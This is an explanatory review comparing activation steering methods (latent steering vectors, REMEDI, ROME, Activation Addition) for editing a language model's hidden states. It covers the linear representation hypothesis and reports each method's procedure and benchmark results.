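# Representation engineering and activation steering compared with learned edits to a language model's hidden states

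## Hidden states and two ways to obtain an edit

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. People usually change its output by rewriting the prompt or by training the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes. Activation steering changes the vectors, or lists of numbers, that the model computes between receiving text and making its prediction, and leaves the prompt and weights unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal workings of AI models, describes the usual form, in which researchers add a vector to these intermediate values while the model runs, which shifts the output towards a chosen behaviour.

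Researchers edit a model's hidden states, the vectors inside it, using another vector that they obtain in one of two ways. Some train this vector, adjusting its numbers in small steps until the model produces the text they want. Others run the model on texts that contrast in some property, such as honest and dishonest answers, record the hidden states, and subtract one set from the other.

### What the model computes

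The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out how this works in the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and most later language models. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that was already there:

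$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $i$ is the token's position, $\ell$ is the layer, and $a$ and $m$ are the contributions of attention and the MLP. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. A hidden state is the vector $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for one token at one layer; many papers call it an activation or a representation. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token. This whole computation is a forward pass, and the model runs a new one for each token it writes.

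Each hidden state has 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2 and can have tens of thousands in large models. Even so, space in the residual stream is scarce. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons (the individual units of the MLPs) as the stream has dimensions. Different pieces of information therefore have to share dimensions, and an edit meant for one may disturb others. Editing is feasible because the stream is additive. Anything added to it stays there until a later layer removes it, so a vector inserted halfway up is available to every layer above, and attention can carry its effects to later tokens.

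### Changing a hidden state

To steer the model, a researcher interrupts the forward pass at a chosen layer, replaces the hidden state, and lets the computation continue:

$$h' = h + c \cdot v$$

The steering vector $v$ has the same number of entries as $h$. Increasing the steering coefficient $c$ strengthens the edit, and making it negative reverses the edit's direction. The model's weights stay frozen (unchanged), so setting $c = 0$ restores the original model.

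For example, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) examines what drives a model into a kind of response the paper labels "derail". The steering vector was the average hidden state from derailing items minus the average from the other items, scaled to length 1. The experiment added multiples of this vector at layer 40, at every token position, while the model answered test prompts that had not been used to make the vector. Half the network came after layer 40 and could act on the edit. The model always chose its most probable next token, so differences between outputs could not come from random sampling. The run with a coefficient of zero served as the control. Other methods edit a single token, or only the positions after the user's prompt, and the formula allows any of these choices.

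*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, points out that adding a steering vector inside an MLP layer is equivalent to adding it to the layer's bias, a constant that is part of the model's weights. A fixed vector that applies to every token of every input could therefore just as well be a permanent change to the weights. The advantage of leaving the weights frozen is practical, because an operator can switch the vector on or off for each request or vary its strength.

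### Concepts as directions

The usual justification for adding one fixed vector to thousands of different hidden states is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 formulation, according to which neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. If politeness has such a direction, moving a hidden state along it should make the text more polite, whatever the text is about.

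The idea grew out of work on word embeddings, in which the vector for "queen" was close to the vector for "king" plus a constant "male to female" offset. Such offsets worked less consistently than this famous example suggests. Lee and colleagues report that one well-known set of embeddings could be used to solve 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

This is still a hypothesis for language models too, and its strong form, that all features are linear directions, looks false. Models represent the days of the week on a circle, and the numbers in two-digit sums on a spiral. The weak form is just that some features are directions. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, find much stronger support for the weak form, though they add that nobody has fully proved the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues object that the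 weak form is almost impossible to disprove, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some". They want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data for each claim.

A model trained on records of Othello games shows why such details matter. Researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a hidden state as input, to tell whether a square held a black or a white piece. These probes were only 62–75% accurate. Probes trained to tell whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were 99% accurate. The model did represent the board linearly, but using a slightly different feature from the one the researchers first looked for.

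Steering is also difficult because detecting a feature is different from changing it. A probe can find information that the rest of the network never uses. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) expresses this difference mathematically. A steering vector $v$ is added to the hidden state $h$, while a probe $w$ gives a reading, $w^\top h$. If one rewrites all hidden states in new coordinates, $\tilde{h} = Ah$, with $A$ an invertible matrix, the steering vector must become $Av$ to have the same effect, and the probe must become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same reading. The two vectors have the same number of entries but transform differently, so the best direction for detecting honesty need not be the best one to add.

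The mathematical arguments for linear structure that Lee and colleagues review apply to the last layer, but experiments mostly find that steering is strongest in the middle layers. In one study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, it was strongest around layer 15 of 28. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. So far, the case for adding vectors in the middle layers rests on experiments, with little theory to support it.

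### Training the edit or computing it

The first way to obtain an edit starts from the wanted output. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, choose a target sentence, begin with a random vector, add it to the hidden states, and measure how probable the model now makes the sentence. Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each number in a network contributes to an error, then shows how to alter the vector so that the sentence becomes more probable. Many repetitions yield

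$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_v \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, v)$$

where $x_t$ is the sentence's token number $t$ and $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The error signal travels back through the model's layers, but only the vector changes. This is gradient descent, the procedure that trains whole models, applied to a few hundred numbers.

A learned edit can compute its vector from a description instead of using one fixed vector. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) presents REMEDI, a method for changing what a model writes about a person or thing. The method trains a small function to turn the model's encoding of a description, such as "plays the oboe", into the vector to add.

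The second way needs no target output. One collects contrast pairs, texts that differ mainly in the property of interest, runs the model on them, and records the hidden states at a chosen layer and token. With $n$ pairs, the steering vector is the average difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(h_k^{+} - h_k^{-}\right)$$

This equals the average over the positive texts minus the average over the negative ones, so it is called the difference in means. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses it. Computing it requires forward passes but no backpropagation.

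Suppose a hidden state had two entries, the first for how cheerful a text is and the second for its topic. Two cheerful texts give (3, 5) and (5, 1), and two gloomy texts on the same topics give (1, 5) and (3, 1). The averages are (4, 3) and (2, 3), and subtracting the second from the first gives $v$ = (2, 0), which changes only cheerfulness. If the gloomy texts had been about other topics and had given (1, 1) and (3, −3), $v$ would have been (2, 4), and adding it would change the topic more than the mood. The vector includes any average difference between the two sets of texts, whether or not the researcher intended it.

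Training tests a learned edit against the output at every step, but the edit may not work on inputs outside its training examples. The procedure for computing a vector never checks that adding it affects the output, so this method relies more on the linear representation hypothesis. Hernandez and colleagues considered basing their edits on a classifier trained on hidden states, but decided against it because information present in a hidden state may have no influence on the text that follows.

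The August 2023 paper on Activation Addition, a method that computes its vector from a single pair of prompts, classifies related earlier work by what a method changes (weights or activations) and how it obtains the change. Latent steering vectors and REMEDI are grouped together because both change activations and use gradient-based search, while Activation Addition takes differences between prompts. The heading for the gradient-based group describes the search as "per-query", which fits latent steering vectors because they require a separate optimisation for each sentence. It fits REMEDI less well because REMEDI's function, once trained, handles people and attributes that were not in the training data.

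Wehner and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the two classes "output optimization" and "input reading", and add a third class for methods that first learn many features without labels and then interpret each one. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) still distinguishes the first two classes, describing difference in means as "optimization-free" and comparing it with trained steering vectors.

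Some work combines both ways of obtaining an edit. Subramani and colleagues trained vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, subtracted one average from the other, and used the difference to flip the sentiment of new sentences. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained probes to decide which parts of a model to edit, then shifted the values there by a difference in means. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, mostly computed their vectors, but one method used such vectors as targets for training small additions to the weights. These mixed cases differ in what the training error measures. For Subramani and colleagues it is the probability of a wanted text, for Li and colleagues the accuracy of a classifier, and for Zou and colleagues the distance between hidden states and their targets.

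### The order of events and the names

Editing activations to control text predates all the methods compared here, which appeared within twenty months of one another. Li and colleagues trace the practice to "plug-and-play" text generation in 2019, which needed repeated forward and backward passes.

| First paper | Method | Where the edit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Latent steering vectors (Subramani and colleagues) | Gradient descent towards a target sentence |
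| April 2023 | REMEDI (Hernandez and colleagues) | Gradient descent towards a target completion |
| June 2023 | Inference-Time Intervention (Li and colleagues) | Difference in means, at places that probes select |
| August 2023 | Activation Addition | Difference between two prompts |
| October 2023 | Representation engineering (Zou and colleagues) | Mostly differences between contrasting inputs; one variant trains adapters |
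| December 2023 | Contrastive Activation Addition (Panickssery and colleagues) | Difference in means over many pairs |

A series of blog posts on Activation Addition preceded the August paper, so that work overlapped with Inference-Time Intervention more than the publication dates suggest.

The names for the field overlap even more. The Activation Addition paper coined "activation engineering" for changing activations at run time to control output, and "activation steering" usually means the same thing. Zou and colleagues used "representation engineering" more broadly, to also include reading (locating a concept in the hidden states and monitoring it) and training that adapts the weights. Two months later, Panickssery and colleagues treated "activation engineering" and "representation engineering" as two names for one set of techniques, which in their account included latent steering vectors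 and REMEDI.

Usage has not settled since. Wehner and colleagues chose "representation engineering" for their survey because it can include changes to the weights. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) defines representation engineering as working directly on activations "rather than via model weight modification", which would exclude the trained adapters in the paper that popularized the term.

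## Training an edit by gradient descent: latent steering vectors and REMEDI

### One vector for one sentence

Subramani and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and trained a vector for each target sentence with up to 500 steps of gradient descent. They then gave the model only that vector and a start-of-text token, generated text by always choosing the most probable next token, and compared the output with the target.

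The sentences were 5 to 128 words long and came from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. The score was BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share and reaches 100 when the texts are identical. Adding the vector at layer 6 at every token position gave a score of 100. Adding it only at the first position still gave 99.8, because attention can carry its effect to later tokens. Changing the layer lowered the score much more, to 34 when the vector was added to the embeddings and to under 7 when it was added just before the final conversion into probabilities, where no layers remain to process it.

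Several different vectors can reproduce the same sentence. Subramani and colleagues repeated the search from eight random starting points for each of 64 book sentences, and for 63 of them all eight vectors worked. The eight vectors for one sentence lay much closer to each other than to the vectors for other sentences, and their average also reproduced the sentence almost perfectly. *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) finds a similar pattern for vectors trained at a model's input, where the solutions for one text form a connected local region.

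Subramani and colleagues hypothesised that a model already contains the information needed to write a given sentence. To check that the vectors were not just memorising strings, they also trained vectors for shuffled book sentences and for sequences of random tokens. Reconstruction was best for the intact sentences and worst for the random tokens, so they concluded that the vectors use what the model has learned about language.

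That conclusion is probably right, but a later experiment suggests that reconstruction is weak evidence of what the model already contains. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per text and placed it at the input of much larger frozen models. A single vector made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from a novel, and up to 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The vector removed a similar amount of uncertainty about both kinds of text, roughly 4,900 bits for the novels and 4,500 for the random words. A vector seems to hold a roughly fixed amount of information, and it can encode more natural text because the model can guess much of it. No model contains a particular list of random words in advance, so perfect reconstruction shows that one vector can make a frozen model write almost any text of moderate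 length, not that the model had stored the sentence.

There is better evidence that the vectors capture some meaning. Subramani and colleagues compared the similarity of pairs of vectors with human ratings of how similar the corresponding sentences were. The rank correlation was 0.52, compared with 0.26 for averages of GPT-2's final hidden states. Methods trained to compare sentences reached correlations of up to 0.77. However, when the researchers sampled 24 new vectors from a distribution fitted to 4,000 trained ones, only five produced full sentences, so the space between the vectors is less orderly than the correlation might suggest.

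The method is an inefficient way to control a model. The user must already have the exact sentence the model should produce, and each sentence needs its own search of up to 500 forward and backward passes. The vector for a 128-token sentence also takes up more space than the plain text, at 1,536 bytes compared with about 900. Halving the vector's length makes it slightly smaller than the text, but lowers the BLEU score to 83.

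The sentiment experiment, which subtracted the average vector for negative reviews from the average for positive ones, didn't need a known output. It still required optimising a vector for each of the 200 reviews behind the averages, which took up to 100,000 steps in total, and another for every sentence to be flipped. Small multiples of the difference often left a sentence unchanged. For "the taste is excellent!", a multiple of 1.5 gave a repetitive string about a bitter taste, and 2.0 gave "the taste is unpleasant." Overall, the method performed about as well as a purpose-built system trained on labelled reviews, though systems that borrowed techniques from machine translation did much better with more data.

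### A function that turns descriptions into edits

REMEDI addresses the main inconvenience of latent steering vectors, the separate search for every output. Hernandez and colleagues train one function on thousands of examples. After that, a new edit only requires a description in ordinary words. The edit changes the hidden state of one token, the last token of the name of the person or thing that the description is about:

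$$z = h_{\text{entity}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

Here $h_{\text{entity}}$ is the hidden state of the entity's name, and $z$ is the hidden state that replaces it. To get $h_{\text{attr}}$, one runs the model on a description such as "plays the oboe" and averages the hidden states of its tokens. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are trained, and they are the same for every edit. They are needed because the model's encoding of the words "plays the oboe" isn't the same as the difference between its encodings of a person who plays the oboe and one who doesn't, so $W$ maps the first to the second.

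The experiments mostly use GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. It has 28 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, according to its host, Hugging Face. $W$ and $b$ therefore contain about 16.8 million trained numbers, which is 0.3% of the size of the model but about 20,000 times as many as in a latent steering vector for GPT-2.

Each training example has four parts. In the paper's illustration, the context is "John went to work at", the entity's position is that of "John", the attribute is "plays the oboe", and the target completion is "the concert hall". Training on this example goes as follows:

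1. The model reads "plays the oboe", and averaging its hidden states gives $h_{\text{attr}}$.
2. Multiplying by $W$ and adding $b$ gives the edit vector.
3. The model reads "John went to work at". At the chosen layer, the program adds the edit vector to the hidden state of "John" and lets the computation continue.
4. The loss compares the model's prediction with "the concert hall", and backpropagation adjusts $W$ and $b$. GPT-J's weights stay frozen.

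The edit changes only the hidden state at "John", so it can affect the prediction after "at" only if attention in later layers carries information from "John" to "at". The model would normally use what it has read about John in the same way.

The loss has three terms. The first makes the target more probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tgt}} = -\log p(t_{\text{tgt}} \mid x, z)$$

If the unedited model gave "the concert hall" a probability of 0.001 and the edit raised it to 0.5, this term would fall from 6.9 to 0.7. (These figures are only illustrative.)

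The second term is for entities about which the model already has a strong association. GPT-J connects London Bridge with London, so an edit that moves the bridge to Arizona has to remove the old fact as well as insert the new one. Training therefore also lowers the probability of the old completion, $t_{\text{prior}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = \log p(t_{\text{prior}} \mid x, z)$$

With these two terms alone, training could find a vector that makes the model write "the concert hall" immediately after "John" and everywhere else. The third term penalises changes to the model's predictions at the tokens between the entity and the target:

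$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{<i}, z)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. In the example, the edited model should still expect the same kinds of words after "John went" as the original model does. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{tgt}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

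Hernandez and colleagues set $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$ for facts about well-known entities. They set $\lambda_1 = 0$ for people identified to the model only by a first name, because there is no old fact to remove.

For a given $h_{\text{attr}}$, the formula adds the same vector to every entity. REMEDI thus relies on the linear representation hypothesis, since it assumes that adding one vector can make the model treat any person as an oboist. Later work has dropped the linear map. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a transformer to turn an instruction into a steering vector, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tests two networks of this general kind.

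### Supplying an occupation

In the first main experiment, the model should know nothing about the people except what the prompt contains. Hernandez and colleagues took the second sentence from each of 10,000 short biographies, because the first often states the occupation outright. They shortened each person's name to a first name and used half of the biographies for training and half for testing. GPT-J then completed prompts such as "Anita has the occupation of", and an answer was correct if the model gave the true occupation the highest probability among 28 occupations.

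With the biographical sentence in the prompt, unedited GPT-J was right 55% of the time. For example, after reading that Anita's legal office serves part of the Eastern Shore, it predicted that she was a nurse. REMEDI raised accuracy to 71% without adding any information about the person, since $h_{\text{attr}}$ was the average encoding of that same sentence. When the prompt contained only the name, REMEDI raised accuracy from 5%, close to chance, to 66%. Adding a vector to one token can therefore provide most of the benefit of including a sentence in the prompt, and with GPT-J it raised accuracy more than the sentence alone did.

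However, the comparison favours REMEDI in that its function was trained on 5,000 biographies with the correct occupation as the target, while the unedited model had seen none of these labels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning which kinds of sentence go with each of the 28 occupations. The experiment did not include a prompt with several solved examples or a classifier trained on the same hidden states, either of which would have helped separate this effect from the benefit of editing. REMEDI did improve the answers when the prompt included the biography, even though it was trained only on prompts without it.

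The version of the paper that Hernandez and colleagues published at COLM, a conference on language models, in 2024 also covers a smaller model and a larger one:

| Model | With biography: unedited | With biography: REMEDI | Name only: unedited | Name only: REMEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 8% | 8% | 1% | 27% |
| GPT-J | 55% | 71% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-2-13b | 71% | 72% | 4% | 64% |

When the prompt includes the biography, the edit produces a large gain only in GPT-J. GPT2-XL could barely do the task even with the edit, and Llama-2-13b already used the biography well without it. When the prompt omits the biography, the edit improves all three models. The edit is therefore more reliable for adding information the prompt lacks than for helping a model use information already there, and the second use matters less as models get better at using their prompts.

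The edits also sometimes failed. After an edit based on a sentence about Mason's degree from a school of dentistry, the model described him as an attorney. It described Ronald, who writes about the Civil War, as a professor of psychology.

### Overwriting a fact

Replacing something the model learned in training is a different task, because the new information has to override the old. The second main experiment tests this with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, such as one that gives the footballer Megan Rapinoe's sport as tennis. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact because earlier tests often used changes to which the model already assigned a high probability. Zou and colleagues later also tried to replace learned information, using representation engineering.

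The same paper introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the main rival in this comparison. ROME also begins with gradient descent on a vector. For each fact, it searches for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model state the new fact when the vector replaces an MLP's output at the last token of the subject's name. A second loss term keeps the model's predictions for "Megan Rapinoe is a" close to what they were. ROME then makes the change permanent. It records the pattern $k_*$ that the subject's name produces inside the MLP, and alters the layer's output weights so that this pattern yields $v_*$:

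$$\hat{W}_{\text{proj}} = W_{\text{proj}} + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

$\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between $v_*$ and the layer's current output. $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text, limits how much the edit disturbs other stored associations. ROME needs no training set, but it has to run a new search for each fact. REMEDI is first trained on thousands of examples and then needs no search, and its edit lasts only while the program applies it.

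Hernandez and colleagues trained REMEDI on 5,000 CounterFact records and tested it on 5,000 others, using five measures, the first four of which come from Meng and colleagues:

- Efficacy is the share of cases in which the edited model finds the new completion more probable than the old one.
- The neighbourhood score shows whether predictions about similar entities survive the edit. For an edit to Rapinoe's sport, these would be other people who really play soccer.
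- Consistency compares the model's text about the entity with Wikipedia articles on other entities that have the new attribute. It uses tf-idf similarity, which measures shared vocabulary and gives rare words more weight.
- Fluency measures how varied the short word sequences in the output are, and falls when the model repeats itself.
- Essence is the tf-idf similarity between what the model writes after the entity's name and "is" before the edit and afterwards. It should be low if London Bridge stops being a bridge.

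Prompting puts a sentence stating the new fact before the prompt. Substitution replaces the entity's name with the name of something that really has the attribute, which shows roughly how high consistency and fluency can go. The first row comes from Meng and colleagues, who used different test records, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Method | Efficacy | Consistency | Essence | Neighbourhood | Fluency |
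|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 16.3 | 29.8 | – | 83.0 | 621.8 |
| Prompting | 80.2 | 21.6 | 40.5 | 100.0 | 591.4 |
| Substitution | 79.9 | 33.0 | 7.5 | 100.0 | 613.3 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 33.6 | 24.8 | 100.0 | 598.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 23.5 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 381.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 43.0 | 27.0 | 79.1 | 620.1 |

REMEDI inserts the new fact more reliably than the prompt does. About a third of the test cases had an attribute that never occurred in training, and efficacy on those was still 95.5, so the result isn't explained by the test repeating training attributes. GPT2-XL and Llama-2-13b showed nearly the same gap between REMEDI and prompting.

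But a single prefixed sentence is a weak form of prompting. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (2023) gave GPT-J demonstrations of how to apply a new fact, and got success rates competitive with those of gradient-based editing methods, with far fewer side effects. The 18-point margin is therefore over the simplest prompt, and may be much smaller over a good one.

The neighbourhood score of 100 is less impressive than it looks, because REMEDI changes only the hidden state of the chosen entity. The neighbourhood prompts are about other entities, so the program applies no edit to them and the model behaves exactly as before. Prompting and substitution get 100 for the same reason. These scores also seem to be on a different scale from ROME's 79.1. Meng and colleagues count how often the model prefers the true answer about a neighbour, and unedited GPT-J does so only 83% of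 the time. Hernandez and colleagues describe ROME's score as a failure in about 21% of cases, but GPT-J fails in 17% without any edit.

ROME has serious side effects that this test mostly misses. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) put the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt. This lowered the score of GPT-J edited with ROME from 79 to 33, and that of the unedited model from 83 to 63. In another of their examples, a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome gave Rome as Obama's birthplace when the prompt mentioned the Louvre first.

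A prompt of this kind would also be a much fairer test of REMEDI, because the edited entity would be present and attention could carry its altered hidden state to the words about its neighbour. Hernandez and colleagues report no such test. Their loss discourages unwanted changes between the entity and the target, but only for the short contexts in the training data. Choosing when to apply an edit is an advantage over changing the weights, but how far a REMEDI edit spreads through a text that mentions several entities remains unknown.

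ROME scores much higher than REMEDI on consistency, at 43.0 against 33.6. REMEDI matches substitution on this measure, but if the first row is a fair guide, it scores only slightly above a model with no edit. REMEDI changes which completion the model prefers far more than it changes the vocabulary of longer passages.

REMEDI scores 24.8 on essence and prompting scores 40.5, so REMEDI's edits preserve less of the original description. Some of this loss is appropriate, because facts about a subject are related. After an edit that made the mathematician Leonhard Euler work in opera, GPT-J described him as a composer born in Venice. Other changes are errors, as when an edit about Japan led the model to describe Wiener schnitzel as an anime series. The essence score doesn't separate the two. An attempted edit that changes nothing also scores well, because it leaves the description intact, and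 prompting failed about a fifth of the time. Fine-tuning outscored REMEDI on essence even though its text was badly repetitive, which is another reason not to read much into small differences.

In the CounterFact experiment, the added vector was much longer than the hidden state it modified, and the edited state was sometimes more than twice its original length. Training sets the vector's strength, and no term in the loss limits it, whereas a researcher sets the strength of a computed vector through the steering coefficient. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a large vector may be necessary for later layers to attend to the edit. The best layer depended on the task. Early layers worked best for overwriting facts, and the researchers chose layer 1. For occupations, early and middle layers performed about equally, and they chose layer 12. They made these choices using 1,000 records from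 the held-out data, so the final scores may be slightly inflated.

A smaller experiment gives the best evidence that an edit changes more than the target words. Hernandez and colleagues added features to common nouns, such as being made of metal to "olive", and measured the probability of related features, such as being shiny. The edits raised that probability by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.4 when the prompt stated the new feature. They raised the probability of unrelated features by only 0.2 points.

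### Using the edit as a probe

A vector that inserts a fact might also show whether the fact is already there. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues left out the entity and kept only the vector that REMEDI would add:

$$d_{\text{attr}} = W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

They computed one such vector for the correct attribute, such as "is located in London", and another, $d_{\text{dist}}$, for a false one, such as "is located in Arizona". If the unedited hidden state of "London Bridge" has a larger inner product with the false attribute's vector,

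$$h_{\text{entity}}^{\top} d_{\text{dist}} > h_{\text{entity}}^{\top} d_{\text{attr}},$$

they predicted that the model would answer wrongly. They ran the test on facts from training and also on prompts that supplied a new fact, where an error meant that the model ignored the prompt.

The paper reports two measures. F1 combines the share of predicted errors that occurred with the share of actual errors that the probe caught. The φ coefficient also takes correct answers into account, and is zero for a probe that does no better than chance. REMEDI's F1 was .39 for facts from training and .42 for facts in the prompt, and its φ was .26 and .24, respectively. A classifier trained directly on examples of GPT-J's errors reached at least .93 on every measure.

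The F1 scores are misleading by themselves. In a control experiment, REMEDI was trained on a copy of GPT-J with random weights, which encodes no facts, and got F1 scores of .54 and .51, higher than with the real model. An untrained model makes many mistakes, so even a poor predictor of mistakes will often be right. The control's φ coefficients were only .09 and .04, which suggests that the probe does detect a real signal in GPT-J. The signal is weak, however, and doesn't generalize well to other models. With facts in the prompt, φ was .07 for Llama-2-13b and .01 for GPT2-XL.

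REMEDI trained its vectors only to change the output, and they were much better at that than at detection. This roughly fits Yao, Li and Liu's argument that the best direction for detecting a feature is not necessarily the best one to add.

Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that anyone using the probe must already know the correct attribute and supply a false one for comparison. They also note that most of their test prompts work without editing in state-of-the-art models such as GPT-4, although they expect the same failures to persist in subtler forms. The first limitation they list is that REMEDI itself needs training data from the relevant domain, with a prompt, an entity, an attribute and a target word in every example. They leave removing that requirement to later research.

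## Computing a vector from one pair of prompts: Activation Addition

*Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) uses two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", instead of REMEDI's thousands of training examples. The method runs the model on both prompts, subtracts one set of hidden states from the other, and adds the difference to the hidden states of the user's prompt.

### The procedure

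1. Choose a positive prompt for the property that the output should have more of, and a negative prompt for its opposite.
2. Pad the shorter prompt on the right, usually with spaces, until both have the same number of tokens. The subtraction pairs up positions, so the lengths have to match.
3. Run the model on each prompt and record the hidden states that enter a chosen layer $\ell$.
4. Subtract the negative prompt's hidden states from the positive prompt's, position by position.
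5. Multiply the difference by the steering coefficient $c$, typically between 3 and 15.
6. Run the model on the user's prompt up to layer $\ell$, add the result at the first few positions, and let the forward pass continue.

At each position $i$ that the padded prompts cover, the edit is

$$h_i' = h_i + c\,(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-})$$

and the later positions stay as they were. The "vector" is therefore a short sequence of vectors, one for each token of the prompts. GPT-2-XL, the main test model, receives a start-of-text token before every prompt. This token's hidden state is the same in both runs, because attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, so the difference there is zero. "Love" and "Hate" are one token each. If the user's prompt is "I hate you because", the edit changes only the hidden state of "I", and attention has to carry the effect to the rest of the text. In one example,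 GPT-2-XL continued this prompt with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the edit, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

Suppose each hidden state had only two entries, and the chosen layer received (3, 1) for "Love" and (1, 2) for "Hate". The difference is (2, −1). A coefficient of 2 turns this into (4, −2), and adding that to a hidden state of (1, 1) for "I" gives (5, −1). The later layers process (5, −1) as if the earlier layers had produced it. A coefficient of −2 would give (−3, 3) and push the text towards hate.

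In this toy example, the added vector is about three times as long as the state it modifies. In a real edit using "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20, a coefficient of 10 makes the vector nearly ten times as long as the original hidden state. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the edited state comes from the steering vector, and they are surprised that the model still writes coherent text.

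The subtraction is necessary. When the researchers added the states for "Love" without subtracting anything, GPT-2-XL kept insulting the reader. This is probably because the hidden state of any short prompt contains a lot of information unrelated to its meaning, and subtracting the state of a similar prompt cancels most of it. The two prompts can even share a topic. Subtracting the states for "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those for "I talk about weddings constantly" gives a vector that makes the model talk about weddings. But a single pair can't separate the intended difference from any other difference between the two prompts, so later methods average over many pairs.

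Turner and colleagues always add the vector at the start of the user's prompt. Adding it at later positions had a stronger effect, but editing the last token reliably broke the output's syntax, perhaps because the model predicts the next word directly from the edited state.

### The wedding vector

In the first version of the paper, from August 2023, most measurements concern one vector, the hidden states for "weddings" minus those for a space. Turner and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". For each layer, they added the vector there with a coefficient of 1 and generated 200 completions of 40 tokens. A completion succeeded if it contained any of nine words, such as "wedding", "bride" or "honeymoon". Without the edit, about 2% of completions succeeded. The edit worked even at the first layer and was most effective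 at layer 6, where over 90% succeeded.

That figure is for the best of 48 layers on one prompt, which the researchers originally chose because it gave the model a chance to mention weddings. Counting words also doesn't measure whether the text makes sense, and the layer with the most wedding words may not be the best one to use. In another test on GPT-2-XL, adding the vector before layer 9 made sentences about the shipping industry harder for the model to predict. Adding it at layers 10 to 17 made wedding sentences easier to predict without affecting predictions of the shipping sentences.

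A larger experiment used 300,000 web documents, half of which contained at least one wedding-related word. It measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the text it reads. The effect of an edit is the ratio

$$\frac{\text{perplexity with the edit}}{\text{perplexity without it}} = \exp\left(\overline{\log p}_{\text{without}} - \overline{\log p}_{\text{with}}\right)$$

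where each bar denotes an average over tokens. A ratio below 1 means that the edit improved the predictions. The ratio fell as the share of wedding words in a document rose, and stayed close to 1 for unrelated documents. In a sample of 500 documents, the edit made "bride" about five times as probable on average and "wedding" nearly three times. The largest average decrease for any token was about 30%. Two unrelated tokens, "OG" and "08", roughly doubled in probability, and nobody knows why.

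The vector might do no more than slip an extra word into the prompt. To test this, Turner and colleagues put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence and compared the perplexity ratios:

| | Activation Addition | The word "weddings" in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding-related sentences | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

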